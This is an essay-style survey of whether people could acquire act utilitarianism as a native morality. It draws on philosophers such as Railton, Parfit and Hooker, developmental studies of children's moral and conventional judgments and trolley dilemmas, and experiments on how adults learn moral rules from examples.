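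Juan is what Railton calls a sophisticated consequentialist. He is committed to leading the life that does the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions. He usually acts for Linda's sake without thinking about the general good, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his life was morally indefensible. Railton counts knowledge, autonomy and several other things as good in themselves, so his theory is broader than act utilitarianism, but a utilitarian can use the same structure.

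He uses the example of a tennis player to explain how an adult could become like this. The player is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly, and a coach tells him to think less about the result and more about the game. The player works at this, comes to love playing for its own sake, and wins more often. He would have abandoned the experiment if it had failed, but he isn't deceiving himself, and he doesn't think about winning during a rally. If this is possible, Williams was wrong to think that people cannot value something for its own sake while knowing what else it is good for.

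Railton accepts that Juan will not always do the right thing. Juan and Linda work in different cities and meet every other week. One week she sounds low, and he considers an extra visit. The fare could instead pay for Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Juan knows that the well would do more good, but he goes to see Linda anyway. Railton says that Juan acted wrongly but may still have the best character open to him. If Juan were the kind of man who would have sent the money, he might have loved Linda less, become more cynical, and done less good over his lifetime.

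Juan is in one respect a promising model for someone who has internalised the theory, because he can sincerely judge his own visit by its consequences and find it wrong. But his commitment consists largely in what he would do if the facts were different. A husband with ordinary morality and a taste for utilitarian arguments could say everything Juan says, and, as with the habitual donor to charity, we could tell the two apart only if the facts changed.

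Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that this condition is itself the problem. Even if Juan never thinks about the general good when he is with Linda, he would leave her if the marriage stopped serving it. Railton's article contains a partial answer, which is that very few commitments are unconditional. A man can be devoted to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, though he cannot put both of them first.

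*The Alienation Objection*, on the website utilitarianism.net, offers utilitarians another reply. They can care directly about particular people as part of their utilitarian motive, without needing a separate, abstract desire for the greater good. This would help Stocker's hospital visitor, who could say that he came for the patient's sake, but it would help Linda less, since an impartial husband would care just as directly about the villagers.

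### Theories that it may be better not to believe

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supplies terms for what worries these philosophers. A theory is indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve its aims achieve them less well than they would with other motives. It is self-effacing if, by its own standard, people should try to believe some other theory instead. Parfit thought that consequentialism might well be indirectly self-defeating, since a world of people who cared only about doing the most good would lose much of what makes life good. He thought it might be partly self-effacing too. Some critics take this as a refutation:

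1. If people generally accepted act utilitarianism, less good would come about.
2. A true moral theory must be one that people could openly teach and accept without violating it.
3. So act utilitarianism is false.

Parfit denied that a theory must be false if it is self-effacing. Railton made the same point with an imaginary demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to think like followers of Kant. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. The demon would make consequentialism dangerous to believe, but he would not make it any less true that the best acts are those with the best consequences.

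The refutation therefore depends mainly on the requirement of publicity, which Rawls defended. Railton considers this requirement unfair to consequentialists because it exempts acts of teaching a moral theory from assessment by their consequences. His objection will not persuade someone who thinks of morality as essentially a public code, and evidence about how children learn is unlikely to settle that disagreement.

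If the theory is self-effacing, however, the absence of native act utilitarians would be poor evidence that children cannot learn it. The most devoted utilitarian parents might have taught their children a different morality because they expected it to have better results.

### The cost of teaching a code

Brad Hooker, who objected earlier to rules that have no place in the criterion of right and wrong, makes the difficulty of moral education part of that criterion. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) he defends a form of rule consequentialism on which an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is roughly the one that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised it. In calculating that value, Hooker subtracts the burdens of getting people to internalise the code, including the time and effort of teaching it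 and the psychological strain on those who learn it.

If *B* is the benefit of a code once people have it, and *C* is the cost of instilling it, then its net value is *B* − *C*. With invented figures:

| Code | Benefit | Cost of instilling it | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Simpler | 80 | 10 | 70 |

The demanding code would be better if children were born with it, but because they have to learn it, the simpler code is better. For Hooker, that makes the simpler code the standard of right and wrong. An act utilitarian can accept every figure in the table and conclude only that parents should teach the simpler code. She will still think that acts are right when they do the most good.

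Railton rejects rule consequentialism because following the best rules could be disastrous where other people do not follow them. Hooker responds by including a rule that people must prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules.

Hooker counts the burden of teaching a moral code to new generations, but not the burden of converting adults who already have another morality, so he is in effect comparing codes as native moralities. He expects that a code consisting only of the instruction to do the most good would be extremely hard to instill, because parents would have to make children almost completely impartial.

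Nobody has measured how much harm such a programme would do, and John Stuart Mill's upbringing, the obvious case to look at, involved a great deal besides utilitarianism. But some harms are likely. The child could nearly always have done more good than she did, so conscientious parents would nearly always have something to blame her for. Other children might not trust a friend who would break a promise whenever that did more good. She would also make mistakes while learning, and a child who misjudges when lying is useful can do more damage than one who has simply learned not to lie. Her parents would have to restrain their partiality to her if they wanted to set an example, and that might do the most harm.

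The source of the costs matters. Suppose that 15 of the demanding code's 40 units are due to friends and teachers who keep contradicting the parents. In Sidgwick's community of utilitarians, that part would disappear, the cost would fall to 25, and the code would net 75, more than the simpler one. But if the 40 units are the cost of overcoming an innate aversion to harming people as a means, they will recur in every generation. And if the children end up with an altered version of the code that is worth only 90, its net value will be 50 after subtracting the 40.

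### Too many combinations to check

A more recent argument comes from computer science. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) asks whether any machine could follow a moral theory perfectly, and begins with the example of a salad bar. Someone who picks every ingredient she likes has to consider each one once, so twice as many ingredients take twice as long. But good ingredients can taste awful together, so to be certain of the best salad, she has to consider every combination, and *n* ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 of them. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take about 34 years to consider at one a second.

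Good deeds combine in the same way. Two charities may do more together than apart, or duplicate each other's work. A donor who could support any selection of 30 charities faces as many possibilities as the diner, before she has estimated the effects of a single one. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Checking every combination is not tractable, because each further charity doubles the work. A computer that could assess a billion combinations a second would deal with 50 charities in 13 days, but would need about 37 years for 60. As an argument against living by act utilitarianism:

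1. Act utilitarianism requires the best available act.
2. In many situations, finding the best act for certain would take more steps than any person or machine could carry out.
3. So nobody can always follow act utilitarianism by working out exactly what it requires.

The conclusion seems right, but it is an objection only to using the theory as a decision procedure, which few utilitarians recommend. Stenseke finds that most of the problems posed by duty-based ethics and virtue ethics also become intractable.

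The distinction between competence and performance helps here too. Someone who knows how to multiply cannot multiply two fifty-digit numbers in her head. Similarly, a native act utilitarian could have the principle even if she couldn't find the best act among a billion, provided that she applied it when there were few enough options, such as the two in the footbridge case.

### Greene's case for changing how people think

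Most of these arguments treat common morality as something worth keeping, at least for everyday use. Joshua Greene's doctoral dissertation, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth about Morality* (Greene, 2002), argues that it serves us badly:

1. Natural selection shaped the human moral sense in conditions very different from ours, so ways of thinking that helped our ancestors to reproduce may now be disastrous.
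2. People take their moral reactions for perceptions of objective fact, and are less willing to compromise when they think that the truth is on their side.
3. Problems such as weapons of mass destruction and damage to the environment require compromise between people with very different moralities.
4. So people should stop talking as if there were moral facts, give up the language of rights and duties in particular, and discuss public questions in utilitarian terms.

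Greene recommends the utilitarian framework because he expects it to work better, not because he thinks it is true. He thinks that no moral claims are true in the ordinary sense. Parfit held almost the reverse, that a moral theory could be true even if people ought not to believe it.

Hare would answer that common intuitions are sound because they give good results in common cases. Greene would reply that people now face different cases, and that intuitions suited to a small band of neighbours give poor guidance about nuclear weapons. Both judge ways of thinking by their results, so their dispute is partly factual, and the answer may differ from one part of life to another. For example, people may do best to keep the usual intuitions about lying to their friends but distrust those about foreign policy.

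Greene's proposal also requires less than a native utilitarian morality. A minister could weigh the harms and benefits of a treaty and still keep a promise to her son without asking whether breaking it would do more good. Greene's later comparison with a grammar that changes overnight suggests that she would keep her old reactions even to the treaty. She could still negotiate in utilitarian terms, as diplomats negotiate in languages they learned at school.

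## What children acquire, and what moral teaching changes

Hare thought people can learn only fairly simple moral principles, and Hooker expects it would be extremely hard to make children impartial. Neither tested his claim. Psychologists have questioned children as young as three, who have had hardly any formal moral instruction but already have firm opinions about hitting.

Moral preferences of a sort may begin even earlier. Infants of five or six months tend to prefer a character who helps another to one who gets in the way. When Margoni and Surian pooled the experiments on such preferences, they found signs that journals had published too few of the experiments that found no preference, so the real effect is probably smaller than it looks. A baby who likes helpers also may not think that hindering is wrong.

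### Hitting, and wearing pyjamas to school

In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel proposed that young children have separate ideas of morality and convention. Hitting is a moral wrong because it hurts somebody. Wearing pyjamas to school is a conventional wrong, because it only breaks a rule that helps a group to run smoothly. Turiel, Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and others described such acts to children and asked questions like these:

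1. How bad is it?
2. Would it be all right if the teacher said so?
3. Would it be wrong in another school, or at home?
4. Why is it wrong?

According to *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), the early studies found that people's answers about moral and conventional wrongs differed systematically. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than a hundred studies in this tradition. Three-year-olds typically say that hitting is wrong everywhere, even if the teacher allows it, and give reasons such as "because it hurts". But they think it is fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees.

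Nucci and Turiel observed three- to five-year-olds in Californian preschools to find out how children might learn to tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention (*Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, 1976). Their first results cover 98 incidents at four schools. After a moral wrong, another child responded in 82.5 per cent of cases and an adult in 37.5 per cent. The child who responded was nearly always the victim, who often cried or shouted. After a breach of convention, an adult was almost always the only person to respond, usually with an order or a request. The teachers were about equally stern in both cases, so a child could not have learned the difference from their sternness. Nucci and Turiel concluded that children can work out what is wrong with hitting from the way the victim reacts.

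The researchers also interviewed children who had just witnessed an incident. In Nucci and Turiel's full study, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (1978), the children classified incidents the same way the researchers did in 83 per cent of cases.

Later findings are mixed on how sharply young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, questioned 62 American four-year-olds, who rated hitting and similar acts as worse than breaches of convention. But when the researchers asked 30 of them whether a teacher's permission would make the acts all right, the children said no 70 per cent of the time for moral wrongs and 64 per cent of the time for conventional ones, a difference too small to be reliable. Nobes and Pawson, in *Children's understanding of social rules and social status*, found that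 children aged four to nine also judge rule-breaking more leniently when an adult does it. By contrast, *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* followed children from age two and a half to three and a half and found that their attitudes to morality and convention developed along distinct paths. Young children seem to treat harm as special, but they may not yet think that only harm stays wrong when an authority permits it.

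A three-year-old who objects to hitting because it hurts is judging it by a consequence, as a utilitarian would, and she apparently doesn't need an adult's order to do so. But she may have learned that hurting people is forbidden without learning that less hurt is better than more, so her objection doesn't show that she would approve of hitting one child to spare two others.

Young children's attitude to rules is another obstacle. *Preschoolers but not adults treat instrumental norms as imperatives* (2017) describes interviews about people who broke rules that were meant to help achieve a particular goal. Most preschoolers thought the rule applied whether or not the person had the goal, whereas adults thought it applied only to people who did. For an act utilitarian, "keep your promises" is a rule for achieving a goal. A preschooler whose parents taught it to her in those terms might well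 take it as an unconditional command, and would then have to unlearn part of it later.

### Trolley cases for preschoolers

Researchers have adapted the trolley dilemmas for children by using toys or pictures. *The contact principle and utilitarian moral judgments in young children* (Pellizzoni, Siegal and Surian, 2010) reports three experiments with 207 children aged three to five and 28 adults. Most children would hurt one person to save five, but only if the rescuer did not have to touch him. Most would not hurt five to save one. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* reports that 87 per cent of these children would act in the switch case and 27 per cent in the footbridge case, compared with 91 and 31 per cent of the adults.

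This result fits the theory of a universal moral grammar well, since it suggests that children reach nearly adult verdicts before they could have been taught much about such cases. Other researchers have found somewhat different results.

Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues (2019), in *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers*, presented five dilemmas to 56 German children aged three to six. A giant ball rolls towards five children, and the participants had to say what a character should do. Most said to divert the ball onto a track where it would hurt one child. They were divided about pushing a child with a big backpack off a bridge to stop the ball, and just as divided about dropping him through a trapdoor by remote control. Physical contact therefore made no detectable difference to the children's answers, although it did to their mothers'. Significantly more children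 chose to divert the ball than to use the trapdoor, which fits the principle of double effect.

A child's background may also matter. Michelin, Pellizzoni and colleagues (2010), in *Should more be saved*, found that monolingual Italian children did not prefer saving more people until age six. Children from a Slovenian-Italian background preferred saving five people at ages four and five, even when that required physical contact. Slovenian-Italian adults were also more willing than other Italians to use contact. If the result holds, a child's surroundings can weaken the objection to contact, but the study tested only 104 children across several experiments and needs repeating.

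The largest of these studies, *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* (Margoni, Nava and colleagues, 2026), tested 537 children aged three to ten in Milan. The children were about 19 percentage points less likely to push than to divert the ball. In both cases, the share who would act rose by about three points with each year of age.

| Study | Result that favours outcomes | Result that favours limits on how harm is done |
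|---|---|---|
| Pellizzoni and colleagues | Most would hurt one to save five | Most would not do it by contact |
| Dworazik and colleagues | No clear majority against the push | More would divert the ball than use the trapdoor |
| Michelin and colleagues | Slovenian-Italian children preferred saving five, even by contact | Other Italian adults were less willing to use contact |
| Margoni and colleagues | Willingness to act rose with age | Fewer would push than divert |

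The rise does not seem to continue into adulthood. Bucciarelli (2015), in *Moral dilemmas in females*, found fifth-graders more utilitarian than adults. *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior* compared 204 people in four age groups and found that objections to harming the one person were most common among younger adults. These findings make it harder to argue that people begin with a firm ban on using others as a means and that reflection later weakens it. The ban may get stronger in adolescence, either because the faculty matures late or because teenagers learn it from other people.

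A child may approve of the push for reasons other than the greatest good. In one of Dworazik and colleagues' stories, the ball was about to crush a pile of toys, and diverting it would hurt a child. More than a third of the children would have saved the toys, but only two of the mothers would. Some of these children perhaps cared less than adults do about a child getting slightly hurt, or more about toys. The victims in all the stories were hurt rather than killed, so the harms were much smaller than in the adult versions.

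### Mothers and their children

Dworazik and colleagues sent the mothers the same five stories four to six months later. Mothers agreed with their own children on 71.1 per cent of the stories, compared with 57.5 per cent when mothers and children were paired at random. The mothers' verdicts accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in their children's.

The effect is modest, but it appeared in all five dilemmas, including the footbridge case, where children were more likely to accept the push if their mothers did. This is some evidence that unusual verdicts can pass from parent to child, which would have to happen for act utilitarianism to survive in a family. The researchers point out that genes could explain the effect as well as upbringing could. A study of adopted children could help separate the two. Whatever the cause, a mother and child can agree about the push without sharing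 a theory.

### What utilitarian children would do with sweets

The same children in the Milan study also played games for candies, which lets us look for a general concern with the total good. In one game, a child and three unseen partners each received four candies and could put some into a bowl. The experimenter would double the candies in the bowl and divide them equally among the four players. A child who put in all four would add four candies to the group's total but get back only two of the resulting eight. An act utilitarian who thought candies were worth the same to everyone would put in all four.

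In another game, a partner proposed how to split four candies, and if the child refused, neither got any. An act utilitarian would accept even an offer of nothing, since refusing would deprive the partner and help nobody. The partners were supposedly different children each time, so a child could not expect a refusal to earn better treatment later.

Older children put more into the bowl, but they also refused more offers, with the chance of accepting falling by about four percentage points per year of age. So with age, these children moved towards act utilitarianism in the trolley cases and the bowl game, but away from it when offered a bad deal. The children who gave utilitarian verdicts in the dilemmas also didn't tend to be more generous or honest. If growing up made children care more about total well-being, we would expect these changes to go together. It seems more likely that they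 were learning several separate things, including not to put up with unfairness.

Half the children had to answer within ten seconds, and the other half had to wait ten seconds before answering. The timing made no detectable difference to their verdicts on the dilemmas, so the verdicts pass at least a weak form of the test of stability under time pressure. But the experimenters explained the stories without a time limit, and Capraro, one of the researchers, had pointed out the same weakness in earlier experiments.

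### Kohlberg and the reasons people give

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists studied moral development mainly by asking children to explain their moral judgments. Lawrence Kohlberg did this with dilemmas. In the most famous one, a man called Heinz has a dying wife, and a druggist is charging far more for the only cure than Heinz can raise, so Heinz breaks in and steals it. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have done so, and why. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* describes the dilemma as a clash between the norm against stealing and the norm of saving lives.

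Kohlberg was interested in the reasons people gave for a moral verdict, not the verdict itself. He sorted these reasons into six stages, which he thought people go through in a fixed order, although many never reach the last stages. The answers in this table are illustrations.

| Stage | What counts | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | He shouldn't, because he will go to prison |
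| 2 | One's own interests and fair exchange | He should, because he needs his wife |
| 3 | Being good in the eyes of others | He should, because a good husband would |
| 4 | Law and social order | He shouldn't, because society would collapse if people stole when it suited them |
| 5 | Rights and welfare that laws exist to protect | He should, because the law is failing to protect her |
| 6 | Universal principles | He should, because any person's life matters more than property |

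In Kohlberg's scheme, utilitarian reasoning belongs mostly to Stage 5. If the stages described how people acquire the principles they act on, nobody could be a native act utilitarian, because everyone would first have to pass through obedience, self-interest and respect for law.

But a three-year-old who says hitting would be wrong even with the teacher's permission doesn't fit Stage 1 very well. Nucci and Turiel objected that Kohlberg treated convention as an inferior kind of morality, which justice replaces after many years. They thought children form separate ideas of morality and convention from early on.

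A deeper problem is that Kohlberg's interviews measure the principles people can state, and young children are bad at stating them. When Yucel and colleagues asked four-year-olds why they had grouped unfairness with hitting or with wearing pyjamas, 60 per cent of one group and 72 per cent of the other gave no reason. Many adults also distinguish means from side effects without being able to state the distinction. A low score may therefore mean only that someone is inarticulate. Conversely, a convert who had just finished reading Bentham could explain Heinz's duty in terms of the general welfare, and her score might rise before any of her intuitions changed.

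Stated reasons may still matter to conduct. Most studies that compared delinquent teenagers with other teenagers found that the delinquent group used lower stages of moral reasoning. But this is a correlation, and verbal ability or schooling might explain part of it.

The same difficulty affects classes in which pupils discuss dilemmas to reach a higher stage. If their scores rise, they have learned to give a new kind of reason. To find out whether they have also internalised the principle behind those reasons, a researcher would need to observe how they treat one another afterwards, or ask for quick verdicts on cases where the new principle conflicts with what they used to think.

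### What adults say about harm and fairness

Native morality is partly explicit from the start, because adults constantly talk to children about right and wrong. In *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed about a million utterances by English-speaking children aged one to six and their adult caregivers. People labelled 1,371 of these utterances, and a program used those labels to classify the rest.

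Words about care and harm, such as "help" and "hurt", made up over 95 per cent of the children's moral language at age one and remained by far the most common. Words about fairness and cheating passed 10 per cent by age six, while those about loyalty and betrayal never exceeded 2 per cent. Children talked less about fairness than adults did and more about cheating. They also said that things were unfair more often than they said that things were fair. The figures overstate how much of this was moral instruction, though, because they include remarks like "help Carrie wash dish".

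Adults also state rules outright. In *Invoking Rules in Everyday Family Interactions*, Küttner, Vatanen and Zinken (2022) recorded parents doing so in English, Finnish, German and Polish when they wanted a child to stop what she was doing. In the Californian preschools, teachers stated a rule after about a quarter of the breaches of convention. But when they responded to one child hurting another, in 85 per cent of cases they explained how the act had affected somebody or drew attention to the victim's feelings.

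Ordinary adults already explain that hitting is wrong by pointing to its effects, so utilitarian parents would not have to invent a new way of talking. But children rarely hear that they should add up those effects across everyone, including people they will never meet. They may also hear less about harm they failed to prevent than about harm they caused. The preschool observers were recording transgressions, and adults do not usually scold a child who stands by while another falls off a swing.

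These conversations bear on the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus. They help explain how children learn that harm is bad and cheating is unfair, since people keep telling them so. They do much less to explain why preschoolers in Germany would divert a ball onto a child but hesitate to drop a child into the ball's path, because most parents could not state that distinction.

### What a conversation can change

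Few experiments isolate which parts of a moral conversation influence children. Li (2022), in *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action*, had children aged four to five and a half discuss with a puppet how to divide things between story characters, one of whom deserved more. The puppet either agreed or disagreed with the child, and either asked for a reason or did not. The children then decided what to do in six more stories. Both disagreement and requests for reasons encouraged fair decisions.

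So a short argument can influence a preschooler's choices in stories, though Li did not measure how the children shared their own things. The children already had some idea that people who deserve more should get more, so Hedgy did not have to teach them a new theory of fairness. Questioning seems to have helped them apply that idea. Utilitarian parents who question a child's moral opinions, hoping she will come to care only about total welfare, may instead find that she gets better at arguing that people should get what they deserve.

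Adults can also influence children just by presenting a choice as a norm. In another of Li's experiments, three-and-a-half-year-olds helped set up a tea party. They were more likely to copy someone who said that people at these parties always used a certain plate than someone who merely felt like using it. This is an easy way to teach a convention, but a child who follows the norm because everybody supposedly does has not yet learned a reason for it.

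Pointing out harm may work better for a utilitarian. The four-year-olds in the study by Yucel and colleagues thought that taking more chalk than another child was only about as bad as wearing pyjamas to school, even when both children had done the same amount of work. Yucel and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which children and adults judged unfairness more severely when they heard how it had harmed the victim. Utilitarian parents who regularly described such effects would probably raise a child who noticed suffering quickly. But they would also have to teach her that an unequal division is not wrong at all if it doesn't affect anyone's overall well-being, and the four-year-olds already thought unequal division was bad.

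None of these experiments compared children brought up on act utilitarianism with other children. Some communities have raised children on a written ideal, but not this one; the kibbutzim, for example, taught equality. Researchers could make the comparison using the method Dworazik and colleagues used with mothers, if they could find enough utilitarian families. They would need to add stories about broken promises and neglected strangers, and to test the children before anyone at home had told them about trolley problems.

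## Experiments that teach people a moral rule

Researchers have also taught moral rules to adults and measured what they learned. Unlike parents, researchers can control exactly which examples or arguments a learner meets. But adults already have a morality, so they fail the test of having no earlier one, however well they learn the new rule, and none of these researchers went on to study participants' children. The experiments can still show whether people extend a taught principle to new cases, and sometimes whether their feelings change and how long they retain what they learned.

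### How examples narrow a rule

Children of three or four who hear an unfamiliar word applied to one Dalmatian take it to mean dogs in general, but after hearing it applied to three Dalmatians, they take it to mean only Dalmatians. Theresa Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, explains that both meanings fit the three examples, but three Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog".

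Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that people work out the scope of moral rules in the same way. Their account relies on what statisticians call the size principle. If a learner sees *n* violations, and a possible rule forbids all of them, then:

P(examples | rule) = (1/size)ⁿ

Here *size* is the number of cases the rule forbids, and the formula assumes that each of them is equally likely to appear as an example. If any of the examples is a case the rule does not forbid, the probability is zero.

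Suppose a new lodger hears her landlady complain three times about mud that somebody has walked onto the carpet. An act-based rule, "do not bring in mud", forbids four things that people in the house might do. An outcome-based rule, "see that there is no mud on the carpet", forbids those four and eight more, such as leaving somebody else's mud where it is. The probability of the three examples is (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the act-based rule and (1/12)³ = 1/1,728 under the outcome-based rule, so they favour the act-based rule by 27 to 1. If the lodger thought the two rules equally likely beforehand, she should now be about 96 per cent sure of the act-based rule.

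*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about experiments by Nichols and colleagues, describes how participants learned a rule from examples in which someone's action caused a certain kind of outcome. They extended the rule to new actions and outcomes, but they did not think that a person broke it by failing to prevent such an outcome unless the training had also included omissions. So participants passed the test of extending a rule to new cases, although the rules were arbitrary and nobody had reason to feel guilty about breaking them.

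Lopez, who worked on these experiments, thinks ordinary scoldings could teach a child to distinguish acts from omissions. Adults may scold a boy more sharply for taking another child's cookie than for not sharing his own, though the other child is equally upset either way. A few such incidents of different kinds might be enough for him to form a general principle.

In his later book *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols extends the account to means and side effects. As May (2023) explains in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, the harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee. One child might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, while another sets off the fire alarm and makes a classmate cry as a side effect. If a learner hears adults condemn only the first kind of harm, then by the size principle she should infer a rule against intended harm. She could then grow up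 objecting more to the footbridge push than to diverting the trolley, without any innate principle that distinguishes them and without anyone having explained the difference.

This is the best answer so far to the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, but it has gaps. The size principle explains how learners choose between rules they can already think of. It does not explain how a child first thinks of a rule about means, and a defender of universal moral grammar could say that this is the innate part. The principle also works only if the examples are representative. A landlady who notices muddy boots but never looks at the carpet would make the same three complaints whichever rule she had in mind. May also points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unwashed dishes, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, so a full account must explain why people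 learn wide rules about some things and narrow rules about others.

The account is fairly encouraging for utilitarian parents who want their daughter to learn that omissions can be wrong. One complaint about mud that someone merely left on the carpet would eliminate the act-based rule, because the complaint has a probability of zero under that rule. A sensible learner might wait for a second complaint, since the first could have had another cause. If parents regularly blamed their daughter for harm she could have prevented, she should learn a rule that covers it. But for the footbridge case, she would also have to learn that she may cause one harm to prevent several, and ordinary life provides few examples of that.

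*Learning social rules* suggests that reflecting on a narrow rule's purpose is another way the rule might widen. Someone who sees that the formula for the area of a parallelogram works by turning it into a rectangle can use the same trick on other shapes. Similarly, someone who asks what "don't hit" is for may decide that it is for preventing suffering, and that it has a loophole if it lets people stand by while others suffer. The post ends by asking how many rules that are not about consequences would survive such questioning. Perhaps few would, but a person who widens her rules by reflection had the narrow ones first, so she would be a convert.

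### Expecting rules to be about acts

In the experiments by Nichols and colleagues, participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of somebody deliberately causing an outcome. The size principle alone does not account for such confidence, because one complaint about muddy boots should favour the narrow rule by only 3 to 1. People seem to expect rules to be about acts before they see any examples.

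Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, propose that people learn this bias, whereas a believer in universal moral grammar might take it to be innate. Most of the rules people encounter are act-based, so they form an overhypothesis, a general expectation about what rules are like, and apply it to the next rule they meet. If so, people who encounter a different mix of rules should form a different expectation.

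Ayars and Nichols tested this in three studies:

1. Some participants learned three rules against allowing an outcome, and others learned three rules against producing one. The first group was more likely to think that a further, new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome.
2. Participants learned either one outcome-based rule or three. Those who had learned three were more likely to interpret a new rule as outcome-based.
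3. Participants read examples of laws that punished either deliberate acts or accidents. Those who had read about accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

In Bayesian terms, an overhypothesis changes the learner's starting odds. The table shows how sure the lodger should be of the act-based rule, first if she starts out thinking it and an outcome-based rule equally likely, and then if earlier houses have led her to think an outcome-based rule nine times as likely.

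| Complaints about muddy boots | Starting with no preference | Starting 9 to 1 in favour of the outcome-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 75% |

Even strong expectations therefore change if all the examples are acts. A child who learned outcome-based rules at home might start to read her school's rules as act-based after hearing teachers enforce them for a few weeks. She would be right to, since the teachers probably mean them that way.

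The studies by Ayars and Nichols show that adults can stop expecting act-based rules after seeing only three rules of another kind. But all three rules came from one experimenter, so participants may have learned only what that experimenter's rules were like. Nothing suggests that they thought differently about killing and letting die outside the experiment. The result also doesn't show that people originally learned their bias toward act-based rules. An innate bias that experience can override, like the soft biases that some linguists attribute to language models, would produce the same result.

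### Teaching by approval

Act utilitarianism is hard to learn under the size principle if parents teach it mainly through examples of wrongdoing. It forbids every available act except the best, so it forbids far more than any ordinary list of prohibitions. A child who hears her parents condemn hitting, snatching and lying should conclude that only those acts are wrong.

The arithmetic is quite different for examples of right acts. Suppose that in each of three situations common morality permits ten acts and act utilitarianism permits only one. If the parents approve of the best act each time, the probability of those approvals is (1/10)³ = 1/1,000 under common morality and 1 under act utilitarianism, so the examples favour the utilitarian theory by 1,000 to 1. So in principle parents could teach the theory quickly by consistently pointing out the right act.

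Nobody has tested whether people can learn act utilitarianism as a native morality, but experiments on a related point give some support to the idea that they can. People normally assume that an act is permissible unless a rule forbids it. Mikhail builds this assumption into his moral grammar, but May reports that Nichols thinks people may learn it from the way others teach them rules. Participants taught only prohibitions tended to infer that everything else was allowed, while those taught only permissions tended to infer that everything else was forbidden. The second inference is much closer to the structure of act utilitarianism. Participants taught a mixture, as most children are, showed some tendency to assume that they were free to do whatever no rule mentioned.

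The child would also have to recognise what the approved acts had in common. If her parents praised her for giving her sweets to a hungrier child, visiting a lonely neighbour and owning up to breaking a window, each act might have been the best available, but each was also kind or honest, and each pleased her parents. Most children would think of those explanations before they thought of maximising total well-being.

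She would face another difficulty when she discovered that other people disagreed. Nichols argues that learners use agreement and disagreement to decide whether a statement is true everywhere or only relative to some standard. In the example that May repeats, an Australian child learns that July is a winter month, hears people in films call it a summer month, and works out that both are right about their own hemisphere. If a girl thought that the bystander should push the man off the footbridge and her friends were appalled, she might similarly decide that pushing was right in her family and wrong in theirs. To prevent this, her parents would have to persuade her that most of the people she knew were mistaken.

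### Rules unlike any known morality

If innate principles limit which moralities people can acquire, some simple rules should be difficult or impossible to learn. Experimenters took one candidate from a remark often attributed to Oscar Wilde. A "Wilde rule" forbids people to allow an outcome but does not forbid them to bring it about deliberately. In the lodger's house, it would be wrong to leave somebody else's mud on the carpet but fine to tread mud into it yourself. No known society has such a rule, although its elements are familiar.

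In the first of three studies, participants expressed a bias against Wilde rules. In the second, participants learned from examples of violations alone, and the bias had a modest effect on what they inferred. In the third, the examples drew participants' attention to the full range of possible violations, and the effect was no longer significant. The experimenters concluded that no hard constraint stops people from learning such rules, and that the bias could come from never having encountered one.

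This counts against a strict version of universal moral grammar, but the evidence is weaker than it might be because adults may treat such rules as puzzles, just as they may with impossible grammars. Someone can learn and correctly report that a rule forbids leaving mud but not bringing it in, without feeling at all that leaving mud is worse.

Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, taught people an even odder rule, based on the number of spots on dice. Their 130 participants imagined that kidnappers were holding two groups of strangers and would release whichever group the participant chose and kill the other. A picture of a die represented each group, with silhouettes of people inside the spots. Both dice always showed the same number of people, but one had more spots and the other had more people in each spot. Some participants were told they were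 "correct" whenever they saved the group with fewer spots, and others whenever they saved the group with more. A third set got no feedback.

After 30 rounds of training, participants made 20 more choices without feedback and kept to the rule they had learned. Those who had learned to save the group with fewer spots did so 94 per cent of the time during training and 97 per cent afterwards. Untrained participants mildly preferred the group with more spots, choosing it about two thirds of the time.

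For the second experiment in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, 240 new participants had the same training, but the final 20 choices were between groups of different sizes. When the die with fewer spots had more people on it, the percentage of choices that saved the larger group depended on the training:

| Training | Choices that saved more people |
|---|---|
| "Correct" for fewer spots | 96% |
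| No feedback | 89% |
| "Correct" for more spots | 66% |

As Kusev and colleagues emphasise, people mostly abandoned an arbitrary rule when following it would let more people die. This suggests that a preference for saving more people is hard to train away. Yet half an hour or less of clicking on dice was enough to lead people to let the larger group die in about a third of their choices. Among these participants, those who had learned the rule best saved the larger group least often.

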